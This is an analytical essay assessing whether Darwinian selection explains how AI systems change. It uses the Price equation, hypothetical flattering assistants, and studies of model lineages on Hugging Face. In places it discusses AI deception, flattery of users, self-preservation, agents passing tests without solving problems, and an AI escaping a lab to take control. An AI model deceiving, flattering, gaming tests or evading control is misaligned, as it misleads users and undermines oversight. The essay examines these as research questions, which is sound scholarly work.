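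This prediction could easily be false. Owners may not notice the errors, or may like Alder's friendlier tone enough to forgive them. If the prediction fails, the analyst can't look for some other respect in which Alder was fitter and count the result as a success. Hendrycks's list of traits that might help AIs spread would make this tempting. It includes usefulness, the mere appearance of usefulness, self-preservation, power-seeking, accuracy, efficiency and simplicity. Each is a reasonable candidate that someone could measure before a product's release, so Hendrycks's argument is not entirely circular. But nearly every successful AI will have at least one of these traits, and Hendrycks does not say how much each one matters.

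### Retention "in any way"

The complaint about loose conditions would remain even if everyone measured fitness properly. Hendrycks counts the retention condition as met if developers make each generation of AIs by copying earlier ones, learning from them, "or being influenced by earlier generations in any way". Training a new model from scratch still counts, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. The condition would fail only if earlier AIs had no influence on how developers built new ones.

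It also confuses influence with resemblance. Suppose a bank reads that a rival's chatbot insults customers, so it orders an extremely polite one. The rude chatbot influenced the polite one, but they differ in exactly the trait that mattered. Lewontin's conditions, as Hendrycks himself states them, require later individuals to resemble earlier ones, so this case does not satisfy them.

Selection also requires offspring to resemble their own parents in particular. In the fur example, the young have their parents' fur rather than the average fur of the herd. If ten companies all train new models on the same public text with the same architecture, each new model will resemble all of last year's models about equally. Even if an unusually blunt model won most of the customers last year, this year's models will be no more likely to be blunt. These models retain a great deal by Hendrycks's standard,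 but selection does not make them blunter because the developers have passed on only what last year's models already had in common.

AIs could fail to meet Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks considers a scenario in which a single AI escapes from a laboratory and suddenly takes control of the world, but rejects it as unlikely. With only one AI, there would be no variation or competition among AIs. The claim that AIs meet the conditions therefore excludes this scenario, but little that anyone observing today's market would expect. In *Underqualified*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2011) quote Max Weber's 1904 remark that the most general laws are "the least valuable" for explaining particular events. They think a theory must give up some generality to have practical uses.

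### Survivors and successors

It would help to use "selection" more strictly. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) write in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* that "selection is always a causal claim". They use "sorting", a term from Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould, only for the observation that some entities survived and others did not. If a herd of reindeer is faster on average after a winter, that is sorting. To call it selection for speed, a biologist needs a causal explanation, such as that wolverines caught the slow ones. Field observations support this explanation, since wolverines tend to kill the less agile animals. An avalanche could also have changed the herd's average speed, but only by accident. Tables of downloads and market shares record sorting in this sense.

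Hodgson and Knudsen also distinguish two kinds of selection, following the geneticist George Price. In subset selection, some members of a population survive and the rest are eliminated, as when a fox kills some chickens or a wave of bankruptcies closes some firms. Each round reduces the variation, so the process eventually stops. In successor selection, which they called "generative selection" in 2006, the later population consists of new entities copied from earlier ones. For example, dark moths escape predators on sooty trees and leave more dark young. This process can continue indefinitely because copying is imperfect and recombines existing variants, which creates new variation.

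The distinction matters a lot for Hendrycks's argument. A large company might have ten AI systems that would take one hour, two hours, and so on up to ten hours to remove. If managers cut costs by removing every system that takes less than six hours, the average removal time rises from 5.5 hours to 8. But no system takes eleven hours, and further rounds of removal will never produce one. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard would still call the survivors fitter, since he measures fitness by a lineage's propensity to persist rather than to reproduce. That is a reasonable use of the word, but producing AIs that are harder to control than any before them would take successors, or some cause other than selection.

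### Four hard cases

Hodgson and Knudsen decide what counts as a successor using three requirements for replication. The source must help cause the copy, the copy must be similar to the source in relevant respects (including the ability to be copied again), and the information that makes the copy similar must come from the source. The copying need not be mechanical, since a person can pick up the habit of using chopsticks from a teacher, from watching someone eat, or from a film.

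Imitating a rival's product can therefore count as replication. Hendrycks mentions companies that copied TikTok by pushing short, addictive clips to their own users. If they took the clip format from TikTok, the format was replicated but TikTok itself was not. TikTok could have lost users to its imitators, in which case selection might have favoured short clips without favouring TikTok. If a company had instead learned from its own research, rather than from TikTok, that people like short clips, the similarity would be what biologists call convergent evolution, though an outsider could not tell the difference by looking at the app.

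Retraining from scratch is harder to classify, because a new model that starts from random weights does not descend from its predecessor as a fine-tuned derivative does. In *Underqualified*, Hodgson and Knudsen discuss a similar question about bicycles, which do not reproduce even though their designs plainly form lineages. They conclude that what replicates in technology is the set of relations among people who know how to make and use the devices. For AI, this would include the training recipe, meaning the code, the data and what the engineers have learned. Selection can act on recipes if developers reuse the successful ones more often. A model's habit of flattering users would then pass to the next model if it came from the recipe, for instance from the way human raters score answers, but would disappear if it came from an accident in one training run.

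Gradient descent is the usual method of training a neural network. The computer calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the model's error, adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this a very large number of times. This isn't selection in Hodgson and Knudsen's sense, although "selecting" the weights that work may be a useful metaphor for engineers. Selection, as they define it, changes the composition of a population while its members keep their properties. The ordinary training procedure changes the properties of a single model, with no population of competitors in which some variants leave more copies than others.

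Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes in *What Does AI Want?*, uses "selection" more loosely. He writes that selection in machine learning operates on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". An animal's genes live or die with its body, but developers can change a model's parameters or discard a training procedure without a whole system dying. Drexler adds that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that run briefly and cooperate with no lasting entity behind them. This would make it a poor interactor, since an interactor has to be a cohesive whole. One of Hodgson and Knudsen's tests is that when the whole perishes, the replicators inside it are likely to perish too. An assistant made of a dozen models could fail this test, because most of the models may keep working in other products after a company withdraws the assistant.

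Boudry goes too far in concluding that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone because deception doesn't affect its future propagation. Customers may keep paying for an assistant that only appears useful, and human raters may reward answers that sound right to them, so deceptive answers can affect which products survive and which parameters developers keep. Boudry also argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that deception seems to lower a model's fitness, because AI companies retrain models that deceive and select against the behaviour in later releases. If so, a model's future does depend on whether it deceives people, or at least on whether anyone notices the deception. Drexler's point is better taken as a warning about units of selection. Training can produce bad behaviour without any struggle for survival among AI systems, and anyone who blames such a struggle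 has to show that it took place.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, is a clear case of successor selection, because its modified coding agents inherit most of their code from a parent and the high scorers leave more descendants. Humans chose the tests, SWE-bench (fixing faults in software) and Polyglot (programming exercises), so humans still largely determine which agents reproduce, as Boudry points out. The word "selection" fits these agents better than it fits almost any commercial AI, but it does not imply that they are escaping human control. If some agents could pass the tests without solving the problems, and their descendants inherited the trick, selection should make the trick more common in the archive until somebody changed the tests.

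### Claims with something to lose

Popper admired risky theories, meaning ones that rule out things that might well happen. A risky claim need not be improbable. Claims about AI that share Darwinian vocabulary differ a great deal in how risky they are in this sense.

"The fittest AIs will spread" is true by definition if fitness means degree of propagation. "AIs vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others" is also true, but it could have been false if there were only one AI. This second claim doesn't support any particular forecast, since it would be just as true if AIs were becoming more obedient every year. Hendrycks's arguments depend on it as a premise, and critics who reject it are probably defending the wrong position.

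The claim that AI systems that are hard to remove will outlast those that are easy to remove is more informative than "the fittest AI spreads", because it could be false. Companies might dislike depending on a supplier and get rid of entangled systems first, or refuse to buy them. An auditor could test the claim by estimating now how long each system would take to remove, then checking in three years which were still running. A bolder claim is that the systems on sale in ten years will be harder to remove than any on sale today, because developers will have copied the survivors. This requires the trait to be heritable and its advantage to last through many rounds of copying, and either condition could fail.

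Claims about deception are the most open to refutation. According to Boudry, a properly Darwinian account would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be heritable and an advantage in the environment where the agents actually operate. Hendrycks expects successful agents to be deceptive, while Boudry expects commercial pressure to breed deception out. They can't both be right about the same market over the same period, so at least one of their claims is more than a redescription. To compare the claims, researchers would have to measure deception in models at release and then track which models, derivatives and training recipes developers reused. Deception would be hard to measure, because companies can only retrain a model to remove the deception they detect. A falling rate of detected deception could mean that honest models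 were outcompeting deceptive ones, or that the tests were missing more of the deception.

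## Variational and transformational change

A real fall in deception could occur because users leave deceptive assistants for honest ones, or because developers retrain the assistants people already use. The average assistant would become more honest either way, but only the users' switching would be Darwinian in Lewontin's sense.

Suppose a taxi company's cars burn less fuel per mile, on average, this year than last. The change is transformational if mechanics tuned every engine, because the individual cars changed. It is variational if the company scrapped its least efficient cars and left the rest as they were, because only the mix of cars changed.

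Levins and Lewontin, in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, write that before Darwin all theories of historical change were transformational. In these theories, a system changes because each of its elements changes. Lamarck's theory is an example from biology. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains that for Lamarck, organisms changed in useful directions to meet a felt need and passed the changes on. Darwin saw that useful traits could build up even if no organism ever changed in a useful direction, as long as organisms differed and some left more young. Lewontin therefore regards only variational change as Darwinian. Variational change is broader than selection, however. If thieves took ten of the taxi company's cars at random, the fleet's average fuel use might happen to fall without anyone altering a car.

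### Copying and rebuilding in culture

In *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), the historian Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin criticized two kinds of theory. One kind described cultures as passing through a fixed series of stages, each more advanced than the last. Fracchia and Lewontin called these theories pre-Darwinian because they describe each society as unfolding like an embryo. The other kind followed Darwin's model and proposed cultural versions of mutation, inheritance and selection. These theories are variational, but Fracchia and Lewontin objected that the theories relied on improvised and oversimplified ideas of how people acquire a culture. They also doubted that replacing the word "history" with "evolution" was useful.

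The sociologist W. G. Runciman disagreed, arguing in *Culture does evolve* (2005) that cultural inheritance is not a metaphor. People pass on information by imitation and learning, the information varies and affects what they do, and some of it outcompetes the rest. The same basic process operates in biology, though the means of transfer differ. Runciman also denied that Darwinian theories of culture bring back the fixed stages, since nobody could predict the future of a species or a culture from laws of development. Fracchia and Lewontin replied that the article had not changed their minds.

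Runciman's point about information is even stronger for AI models than for cultures, because a computer copies the numbers exactly when a developer downloads Qwen's weights. But this argument doesn't establish how much of the change happens by selection.

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that people rebuild much of what they learn instead of copying it, which suggests that selection may play a small part in culture. If a lecturer misspells a word, a student taking notes will usually write it correctly, whereas a copying process would preserve the mistake. When many people make similar changes as they rebuild what they learn, their versions converge on certain forms, which Claidière and colleagues call attractors.

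One of their examples is the Latin word "data" in an English-speaking community, where some people say "dar-ta" and others "day-ta". In their model, each utterance of either pronunciation leads to five more of the same kind. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four utterances of "day-ta", because hearers fit the word to English sounds, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 of "dar-ta". If "day-ta" starts at one utterance in a thousand, it reaches 44 percent after one step and settles at 86 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a form can become dominant without being any better at producing copies of itself.

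Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction, in which a form becomes common mainly by producing more of itself. They leave the relative importance of copying and rebuilding in each case to empirical research, though they expect copying to matter more for the sounds of words than for their meanings. "Attraction" is no more of an explanation than "selection" is because, as they acknowledge, it only describes a pattern, and the explanation has to come from particular causes, such as the sounds that English speakers find natural.

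AI developers also modify what they borrow. Claidière and colleagues describe an experienced cook who adapts a new recipe to his own taste from the start, and a laboratory that borrows a rival's training method may well do the same.

Rebuilding fits neither of Lewontin's categories neatly. No utterance of "dar-ta" turns into "day-ta", so no member of the population changes. New utterances replace old ones, but the direction of the change comes from what hearers do to the word. The Price equation avoids this difficulty by separating the effect of some members having more descendants than others from the effect of descendants differing from their sources.

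### The Price equation term by term

The equation, which George Price published in 1970, is:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of some trait for one member of the population, such as the length of an animal's fur, and z̄ is the average over all members. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation, or one year, to the next. A member's fitness, w, is the number of descendants it has in the later population, and w̄ is the average fitness. This is realised fitness, so an analyst can calculate it only once the later population exists.

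The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness w and the trait z. It equals the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if members with more of the trait tend to have more descendants, and negative if they tend to have fewer.

E(w Δz) is the transmission term. Without the bar, Δz means the difference between a member's descendants and the member itself. The term is the average, over all members, of this difference multiplied by the member's fitness, so members with many descendants count for more. A member that survives counts as its own descendant, so the term includes changes in survivors as well as differences between parents and offspring. Dividing both terms by w̄ gives their contributions to the change in the average.

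*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation from definitions alone, on a scale where average fitness is 1. Without that scaling, each member has w descendants with a trait value of z + Δz, so the descendants' average trait value is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, where w̄ is average fitness. Multiplying this by w̄ gives E(wz) + E(w Δz). Subtracting w̄z̄, where z̄ is the old average trait value, gives w̄Δz̄ = [E(wz) − w̄z̄] + E(w Δz). The bracketed term is the covariance of w and z, and E(w Δz) is the transmission term.

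This derivation doesn't depend on what caused the change, so the equation holds for any change in an average. If every pupil in a class grows five centimetres in a year and nobody joins or leaves, then every w is 1, the covariance is zero and the transmission term is five centimetres. Gardner adds that the two groups need not be separated in time, since the equation can also describe a difference between places. The fact that a population satisfies the Price equation is therefore not evidence that selection acted on it.

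Gardner cites Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compared the Price equation to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner answers that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. Gardner values the equation because it defines selection in a completely general way, and holds that predictions require a more specific model. Nettle also calls the equation a tautology and notes that both of its terms may change in the next generation. A researcher can use the equation to decide what to measure, but needs the measurements to find out whether selection mattered.

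### Selection for flattery while flattery falls

Suppose two lineages of AI assistant, Cedar and Maple, are used equally. Cedar flatters its users in 20 percent of its answers and Maple in 40 percent, so the average is 30 percent. Over the next year, Cedar's use stays level and Maple's grows by half. Maple now has 60 percent of all use, which raises the average to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 32 percent. The companies that make the assistants then release updates that halve the rates of flattery to 10 and 20 percent, and the average falls to 16 percent.

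| | Cedar | Maple | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery rate at the start (z) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Later use divided by earlier use (w) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| w × z | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Change in flattery rate (Δz) | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| w × Δz | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.20 |

The covariance is 0.40 − 1.25 × 0.30 = 0.025, and the transmission term is −0.20. Their sum, −0.175, equals the average fitness (1.25) times the total change (−0.14). Dividing each term by 1.25 gives a contribution of +0.02 from selection and −0.16 from transmission.

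So selection favoured flattery even though average flattery fell by almost half. If companies stopped working to reduce flattery and users kept moving towards Maple, it would start to rise. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the market selects against flattery and that companies could stop this work.

This mistake is less likely in biology. DNA copying is faithful and mutations have no bias towards usefulness, so the transmission term is usually close to zero and a steady trend is good evidence of selection. Nettle used simulations to show why the same inference fails for culture. Each ran for 20 generations of 1,000 singers, with every new singer learning from five in the previous generation. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and reproduced the songs accurately. In the second, they chose teachers at random but tended to forget surprising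 details and fill in more obvious ones. In the third, they preferred virtuosos with complicated songs but simplified what they had learned. Songs became steadily simpler in all three, and the graphs of the averages look almost identical, even though selection in the third simulation favoured complicated songs throughout.

AI developers alter their models on purpose, so we have no reason to expect the transmission term for AI to be close to zero either. This is another reason to doubt that selection explains the loss of safety properties that Hendrycks sees in the history of AI.

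Researchers can sometimes separate the terms by experiment. In a transmission chain, each participant reproduces what the previous participant produced, so every version has exactly one descendant and selection is impossible. Nettle reports that regular grammar and familiar musical rhythms emerge in these chains anyway. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas measured both effects for stories and found that disgusting content had an advantage both when people chose what to read and when they retold it. To do the same for AI assistants, someone would need to test each version for flattery and record how many people used it.

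Even then, a positive covariance would not show that users like flattery, since Maple, like the pre-installed assistant Alder, might have grown because of a contract with a phone maker. For Nettle, the covariance is selection, whereas Hodgson and Knudsen would call it sorting until someone had identified the cause. Gardner averages fitness over all the ways things might have turned out, which would remove the effects of chance but not of a contract.

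### What the equation says about Hendrycks and his critics

The Price equation doesn't require one generation to resemble the next, although Hendrycks writes that this similarity is its only requirement and that the equation formally justifies each of Lewontin's conditions. Suppose each update had reset flattery to 0.30, whatever the rate was before. Cedar's rate would have risen by 0.1 and Maple's would have fallen by 0.1, giving a transmission term of (0.1 − 0.15)/2 = −0.025. This cancels the covariance of 0.025, so the average stays at 0.30. The equation still holds, although neither assistant passed on its own level of flattery.

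Hendrycks's remark is partly true, however, in the sense that the equation explains why Lewontin's conditions matter. The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line for fitness against the trait, so it is zero if members don't vary in the trait or if fitness has no linear relation to it. The reset example shows what happens without heredity.

Aldrich and colleagues treat the size of the two terms as an empirical matter, so Hendrycks's claim that selection may dominate AI development is testable. If it is right, the covariance should account for most of the change in traits such as deception or resistance to shutdown, and the cause should be an advantage the trait provides.

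Aldrich and colleagues are less convincing when they add that useless novelties could not be removed without selection. The updates to Cedar and Maple removed half of the flattery without either assistant losing a user. A generalized Darwinist could reply that the engineers probably tried several changes and kept the best, which would be selection among the changes. That may be true, but engineers selecting among their own drafts would not support a forecast that competition among AI systems will override what engineers want.

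The measurement also involves a choice of method. If both companies had released their updates at the start of the year, and users had then moved in the same way, the average would have gone from 0.30 to 0.15 and then to 0.16. The starting and final averages are unchanged, but the movement of users now accounts for a rise of 0.01 instead of 0.02. An analyst with figures only for the start and end of the year could justify either split. Economists have the same problem when they divide up the growth of an industry's productivity. In this example, the choice affects the size of selection's contribution but not its direction.

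### Browsers that change and users who switch

Hendrycks's example of web browsers combines both kinds of change. He writes that browsers evolve every week as developers fix bugs and security holes. These patches are transformational because they alter a browser that people continue to use. When people left Internet Explorer for Chrome, the change was variational because the mix of browsers in use changed, even if neither browser did.

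A historian could find out how much of the improvement in browser security came from selection by recording each browser's share of users and its known security holes at the start and end of a year. The improvement came from patches if most people kept the same browser and every browser became safer, and from selection if the browsers stayed the same and people moved to the safer ones. Hendrycks's account includes both processes but doesn't indicate how much each contributes.

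The distinction is especially important for Hendrycks's claims about speed. The weekly changes in the browser example are all patches. Hendrycks similarly argues that AIs could modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, giving evolutionary forces ample opportunity to shape the AI population. But rapid modification is evidence only of rapid transformation. Selection also requires some AI systems to gain users, copies or resources at the expense of others, which takes time. Companies that sign yearly software contracts, for example, may switch systems only when those contracts end.

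The two kinds of change also affect each other. Chrome's developers added support for video, tabs and a pop-up blocker, and Hendrycks says these features attracted more users. So changes to the browser caused some of the later switching. The switching would correctly count as selection in the Price equation, but the equation would not show that deliberate design created the difference between the browsers.

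### How fast populations adapt when learning is inherited

Theoretical work supports the idea that rapid adaptation need not depend much on selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations that adapt by selection alone with populations whose members also learn and pass on what they have learned. In the model, each generation faces one of two conditions, such as a wet year or a dry year. Members prepared for the right condition reproduce, and the others leave no offspring. Because all members face the same weather, a lineage that always prepares for wet years will die out in the first dry one. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run prepares its members in proportion to the odds, so if 60 percent of years are wet, 60 percent of its members prepare for a wet year.

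Lo and Zhao measure how badly a population is adapted by the growth it loses, which they call growth regret:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Here p is the probability of a wet year and f is the share of members prepared for one. R is zero when f equals p, and for small differences between them it grows roughly with the square of the difference.

In their main numerical example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One member in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still behave in the old way. With selection alone, the population takes about 145 generations on average to reduce its growth regret to 1 percent of the starting level. If the badly adapted lineage can learn, closing a tenth of its remaining gap each generation and passing on the improvement, the time falls to 22 generations. If it also tries one random improvement per generation,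 which closes up to half of the gap before learning begins, the time falls to 6.2.

Selection is slow in this example mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts rare. Lo and Zhao's formula for very rare lineages gives a delay of roughly ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114 generations. If no member had the right behaviour at the start, selection could never produce it, because the model leaves out mutation, but learning would still bring the population to the new optimum.

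Selection still operates when learning is inherited, but it weakens as the badly adapted lineage improves, because the two lineages become more alike and the difference in their growth rates shrinks. In the long run, learning accounts for nearly all of the change. If AI companies learn quickly from their own mistakes and from one another, their products may change very fast while selection among those products contributes little.

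In this example, however, learning guarantees faster long-run adaptation only if it closes more than 7.8 percent of the gap per generation. If it closed only 5 percent, a population relying on selection alone would eventually overtake the learning population. Slow learning improves the badly adapted lineage just enough to keep selection from removing it. Something similar could happen if a poor assistant received just enough updates to keep its customers from leaving.

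These numbers come from a model with chosen parameters, and a generation that includes learning and testing might take longer than one that doesn't. Lo and Zhao also assume at first that learning always moves behaviour in the right direction. When they drop this assumption and give the learning lineage a faulty test, it settles on the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. The population then recovers through selection, as the lineage that behaves correctly outgrows the other. If the test is only slightly wrong, the recovery can take an extremely long time. In AI, this would reverse the Cedar and Maple example. Companies with a bad test would make their assistants more flattering with every update, while users slowly moved to a blunter one.

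### Whether a new version is a new member

Whether a change alters the members of a population or replaces them depends on what counts as a member. Suppose a company serves 99 percent of its customers with version 4 of its assistant, which flatters in 40 percent of answers, and tests version 5, which flatters in 20 percent, on the other 1 percent. One night it moves everyone to version 5, and the average rate of flattery falls from 39.8 percent to 20 percent.

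If the unit is the lineage, one assistant has changed and kept all its customers, so the covariance is zero and the whole fall of 0.198 belongs to the transmission term. If the unit is the version, neither version has changed. Version 4 has lost all its customers and version 5 has gained a hundred times as many as it had, so the whole fall belongs to the selection term. Both calculations are correct, so whether selection accounts for all of the fall or none of it depends on the choice of unit.

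The better unit depends on which process the analyst wants to explain. Hendrycks's forecast is about competition that humans cannot easily control, but here the company made one decision and its customers had no choice. This was selection among versions only in the sense that a breeder selects. The lineage is a better unit for studying competition between this company and its rivals. If the company had offered both versions and customers had gradually moved to version 5, the version would be a reasonable unit too. An analyst should choose the unit before looking at the results and keep to it.

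How a company distributes its models also affects which kind of change occurs. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can withdraw the old version and move every user to the new one, so an improvement can be mostly transformational. When it publishes the weights, as Alibaba does with Qwen, anyone who has downloaded the old version can keep using it and building on it. The new version then joins the old one in the population and developers choose between them, so the same improvement can be mostly variational.

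Some cases have no good solution, because the Price equation also requires knowing which members descend from which. Nettle repeats Godfrey-Smith's warning that something with too many parents has no parents at all. A fine-tuned derivative of Qwen has one obvious parent, but a model trained from scratch on web pages containing the output of many earlier assistants may inherit a little from all of them, and nobody can say how many descendants each assistant had. Researchers could still measure whether the new model flatters more than the old ones, but they could not tell how much of the difference was due to selection.

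## How AI models have changed in practice

Fine-tuned models are easier to trace than models trained from scratch, because many developers name the model they started from. Hugging Face provides a tag for this, and anyone can follow the tags from child to parent back to a base model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws such family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Some other lines of descent span nearly 40 generations.

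### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues wanted to know whether models inherit traits as organisms do. They used each model's metadata in place of DNA. These are the labels on the model's page that give its licence, task, languages and software library. They scored each pair of models by how much the terms in their labels overlapped, giving rare terms more weight. They included only fine-tuning links in this comparison, because compressed copies and small add-ons rarely have derivatives of their own, and a model merged from several parents does not fit in a tree.

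Models from the same family tree resembled each other much more than random pairs did, so there is a kind of heredity. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has 20 labels, and two of them change at random in each of its two children. Each child differs from the parent in two labels, but the children will usually differ from each other in about four. If the developers of both children instead make the same two changes, the children have identical labels but still differ from the parent in two. The finding therefore suggests that developers alter models in similar directions at each step.

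One of these directions is away from restrictive licences. The licence changed in 14.98 percent of 320,065 inheritances, or about 48,000 times. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many of these changes as possible ran from an earlier licence to a later one. The best ordering fits about 84 percent of the changes, and they estimate that an ordering could fit only about half if the changes were random. Most of the early licences restrict what users may do, such as Google's Gemma licence and Meta's Llama licences. Most of the later ones are either permissive or "copyleft" (derivatives must stay open on the same terms). Derivatives of Gemma most often switch to the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, although Gemma's terms require developers to pass on the Gemma agreement.

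Other labels also change in consistent directions. Derivatives list fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly list only English. Their documentation is about half as long. The task label changes between parent and derivative in 23 percent of cases, and 95 percent of those changes fit a single ordering of tasks.

These changes fall under the transmission term of the Price equation, because a developer who fine-tunes a Gemma model and relabels it "MIT" alters a trait in passing it on. Laufer and colleagues describe "environmental pressures" on models and suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. They may be right about the preference, but pressure on developers to relabel their models is not selection among the models.

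The study does not connect traits to rates of copying, so the selection term remains unknown. If models with restrictive licences had more derivatives than those with permissive licences, the term could have the opposite sign, as it did for flattery in the Cedar and Maple example.

Metadata are also a poor guide to behaviour. Changing a model's licence does not change its weights, and a derivative whose metadata list only English may still answer questions in French. Software may account for some of the likeness between siblings. About 30 percent of derivatives have documentation labelled as automatically generated, probably because popular fine-tuning libraries write it. Developers who use the same library will therefore get the same text even if they made different decisions.

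### Trees drawn from weights and outputs

In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face lacked information about which models they descended from, and developed a way to recover it from the weights. Their method links the models whose weights are closest, then uses the number of extreme weights, which tends to fall during fine-tuning, to decide which model came first. On five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it got all but one of the links right.

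Weights show the opposite pattern of family resemblance. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier three times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed. Each resulting model's weights were closer to the parent's than to its siblings', as one would expect from random copying errors. Yet three developers following this recipe would all have been doing exactly the same thing. Weights can diverge while behaviour moves in the one direction developers want, so neither weights nor labels can replace a test of what the models do.

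Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, compared models' outputs, which is closer to comparing behaviour and also let them include closed models. They gave 111 open and 45 closed language models the openings of texts and recorded how each model continued them. They treated each opening as a gene and each continuation as a variant of that gene, then applied a standard formula for genetic distance. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the method recovered the known family tree. The distances also predicted scores on standard tests fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.68.

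However, the algorithm will draw a tree from any table of distances. Some of OpenAI's early GPT-3 models landed near models from other organizations, and Yax and colleagues suggest that they were trained on the same public archive of web pages, which would explain the similarity without common descent. The algorithm also assumes that ancestors are extinct. Mistral 7B was still in use alongside its descendants, so the tree showed it as their cousin rather than their ancestor.

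How long an inherited mark lasts depends on the mark and on how much developers change the model. Chen, Tan and colleagues looked for statistical traces that image generators leave in their pictures (*Fingerprints Run in the Family*, 2026). They traced lightly altered descendants and merged models to the right base in 551 of 576 sets of images, but heavily restyled ones in only 1 of 360. Swapping only the decoder, which turns the model's internal result into pixels, made all 24 sets look like they came from a different base model. An investigator could thus identify a model's parent from a trace that has little to do with what users like about the model.

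Even a perfectly accurate family tree of AI models would not be evidence of selection. Scholars draw family trees of medieval manuscripts from the mistakes that scribes copied from one another, but they don't conclude that some manuscripts were copied more often because of their mistakes. A tree shows how many descendants each member has, which the Price equation needs, but it doesn't identify a trait that explains those numbers.

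### Quality and downloads

Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested whether the most downloaded models are the best ones. They evaluated more than 2,000 fine-tuned models, comparing each only with relatives that need the same computing power to run. They found obscure models that beat the popular ones in all four families. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the popular choice solved 83.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while a rarely downloaded relative solved 96 percent. Over 90 percent of these "hidden gems" had no documentation of the skill they excelled at, so users had little chance of finding them.

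Kahana and colleagues conclude that users do not reliably find the best models, and their evidence supports this. But quality may still affect downloads. On a broader mix of tasks, the best of the popular Llama versions ranked 41st in its family, well above the average rank of about 271st for a model picked at random. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a very weak correlation between popularity and performance, so the strength of the relationship seems to depend on which models and tasks researchers compare.

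Downloads are an awkward measure of fitness. Kahana and colleagues report that 0.0015 percent of models receive 95 percent of all downloads, which would be about 30 models out of two million. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted at most one download per user per day and found much less concentration, with the top 2,875 models receiving about half of the downloads. Much of the raw traffic comes from programs that fetch old models automatically. For example, one popular tool for running language models downloads a small 2022 model whenever its developers test their code. For some analyses, Longpre and colleagues therefore count only downloads within a year of a model's release.

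Weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025 show that the average model downloaded in 2025 was 17 times as large as in 2020. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. If the unit of analysis is the individual model, the increase in size came from users moving to larger models, but if it is the company's lineage, much of the increase would count as transmission. Download totals alone cannot show whether users preferred larger models or took whatever their usual supplier released next.

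### Texts passed from model to model

Experiments with chains of language models remove this uncertainty because they involve no competition. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text, passed its output to a fresh copy of the same model, and continued for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

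To find out where the chains were heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value of a property from its initial value:

final = I + s × initial

If s lies between −1 and 1, each successive chain brings the property closer to I/(1 − s), which they call the attractor. With invented values of I = 300 characters and s = 0.4, a text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after one chain and 580 after two, while a text of 100 grows to 340 and then 436, so both approach 500. The property approaches the attractor faster when s is closer to 0.

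Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. The pull was strongest for toxicity, which fell quickly towards zero, and open-ended instructions made the pull stronger. Each text had only one successor, so this drift came from each model's bias and not from selection. Starting from the same texts, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened them on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Developers can shift such biases by training, since models tuned to follow instructions settled on shorter texts than their base models did.

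Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains and described one result as "selective survival". They passed a 195-word news story containing 26 facts through a chain of 100 copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. About nine facts remained at the end, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while expressions of doubt and supporting details disappeared.

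There was no selection among texts, but there was selection among facts in the Price equation's sense, because some facts reappeared in the next text and others did not. Either way, the cause was that each copy had instructions to share "the important parts", and Gemini consistently treated names as more important than doubts. The result is useful to anyone who relies on AI summaries of AI summaries, but it is not evidence about which AI systems spread.

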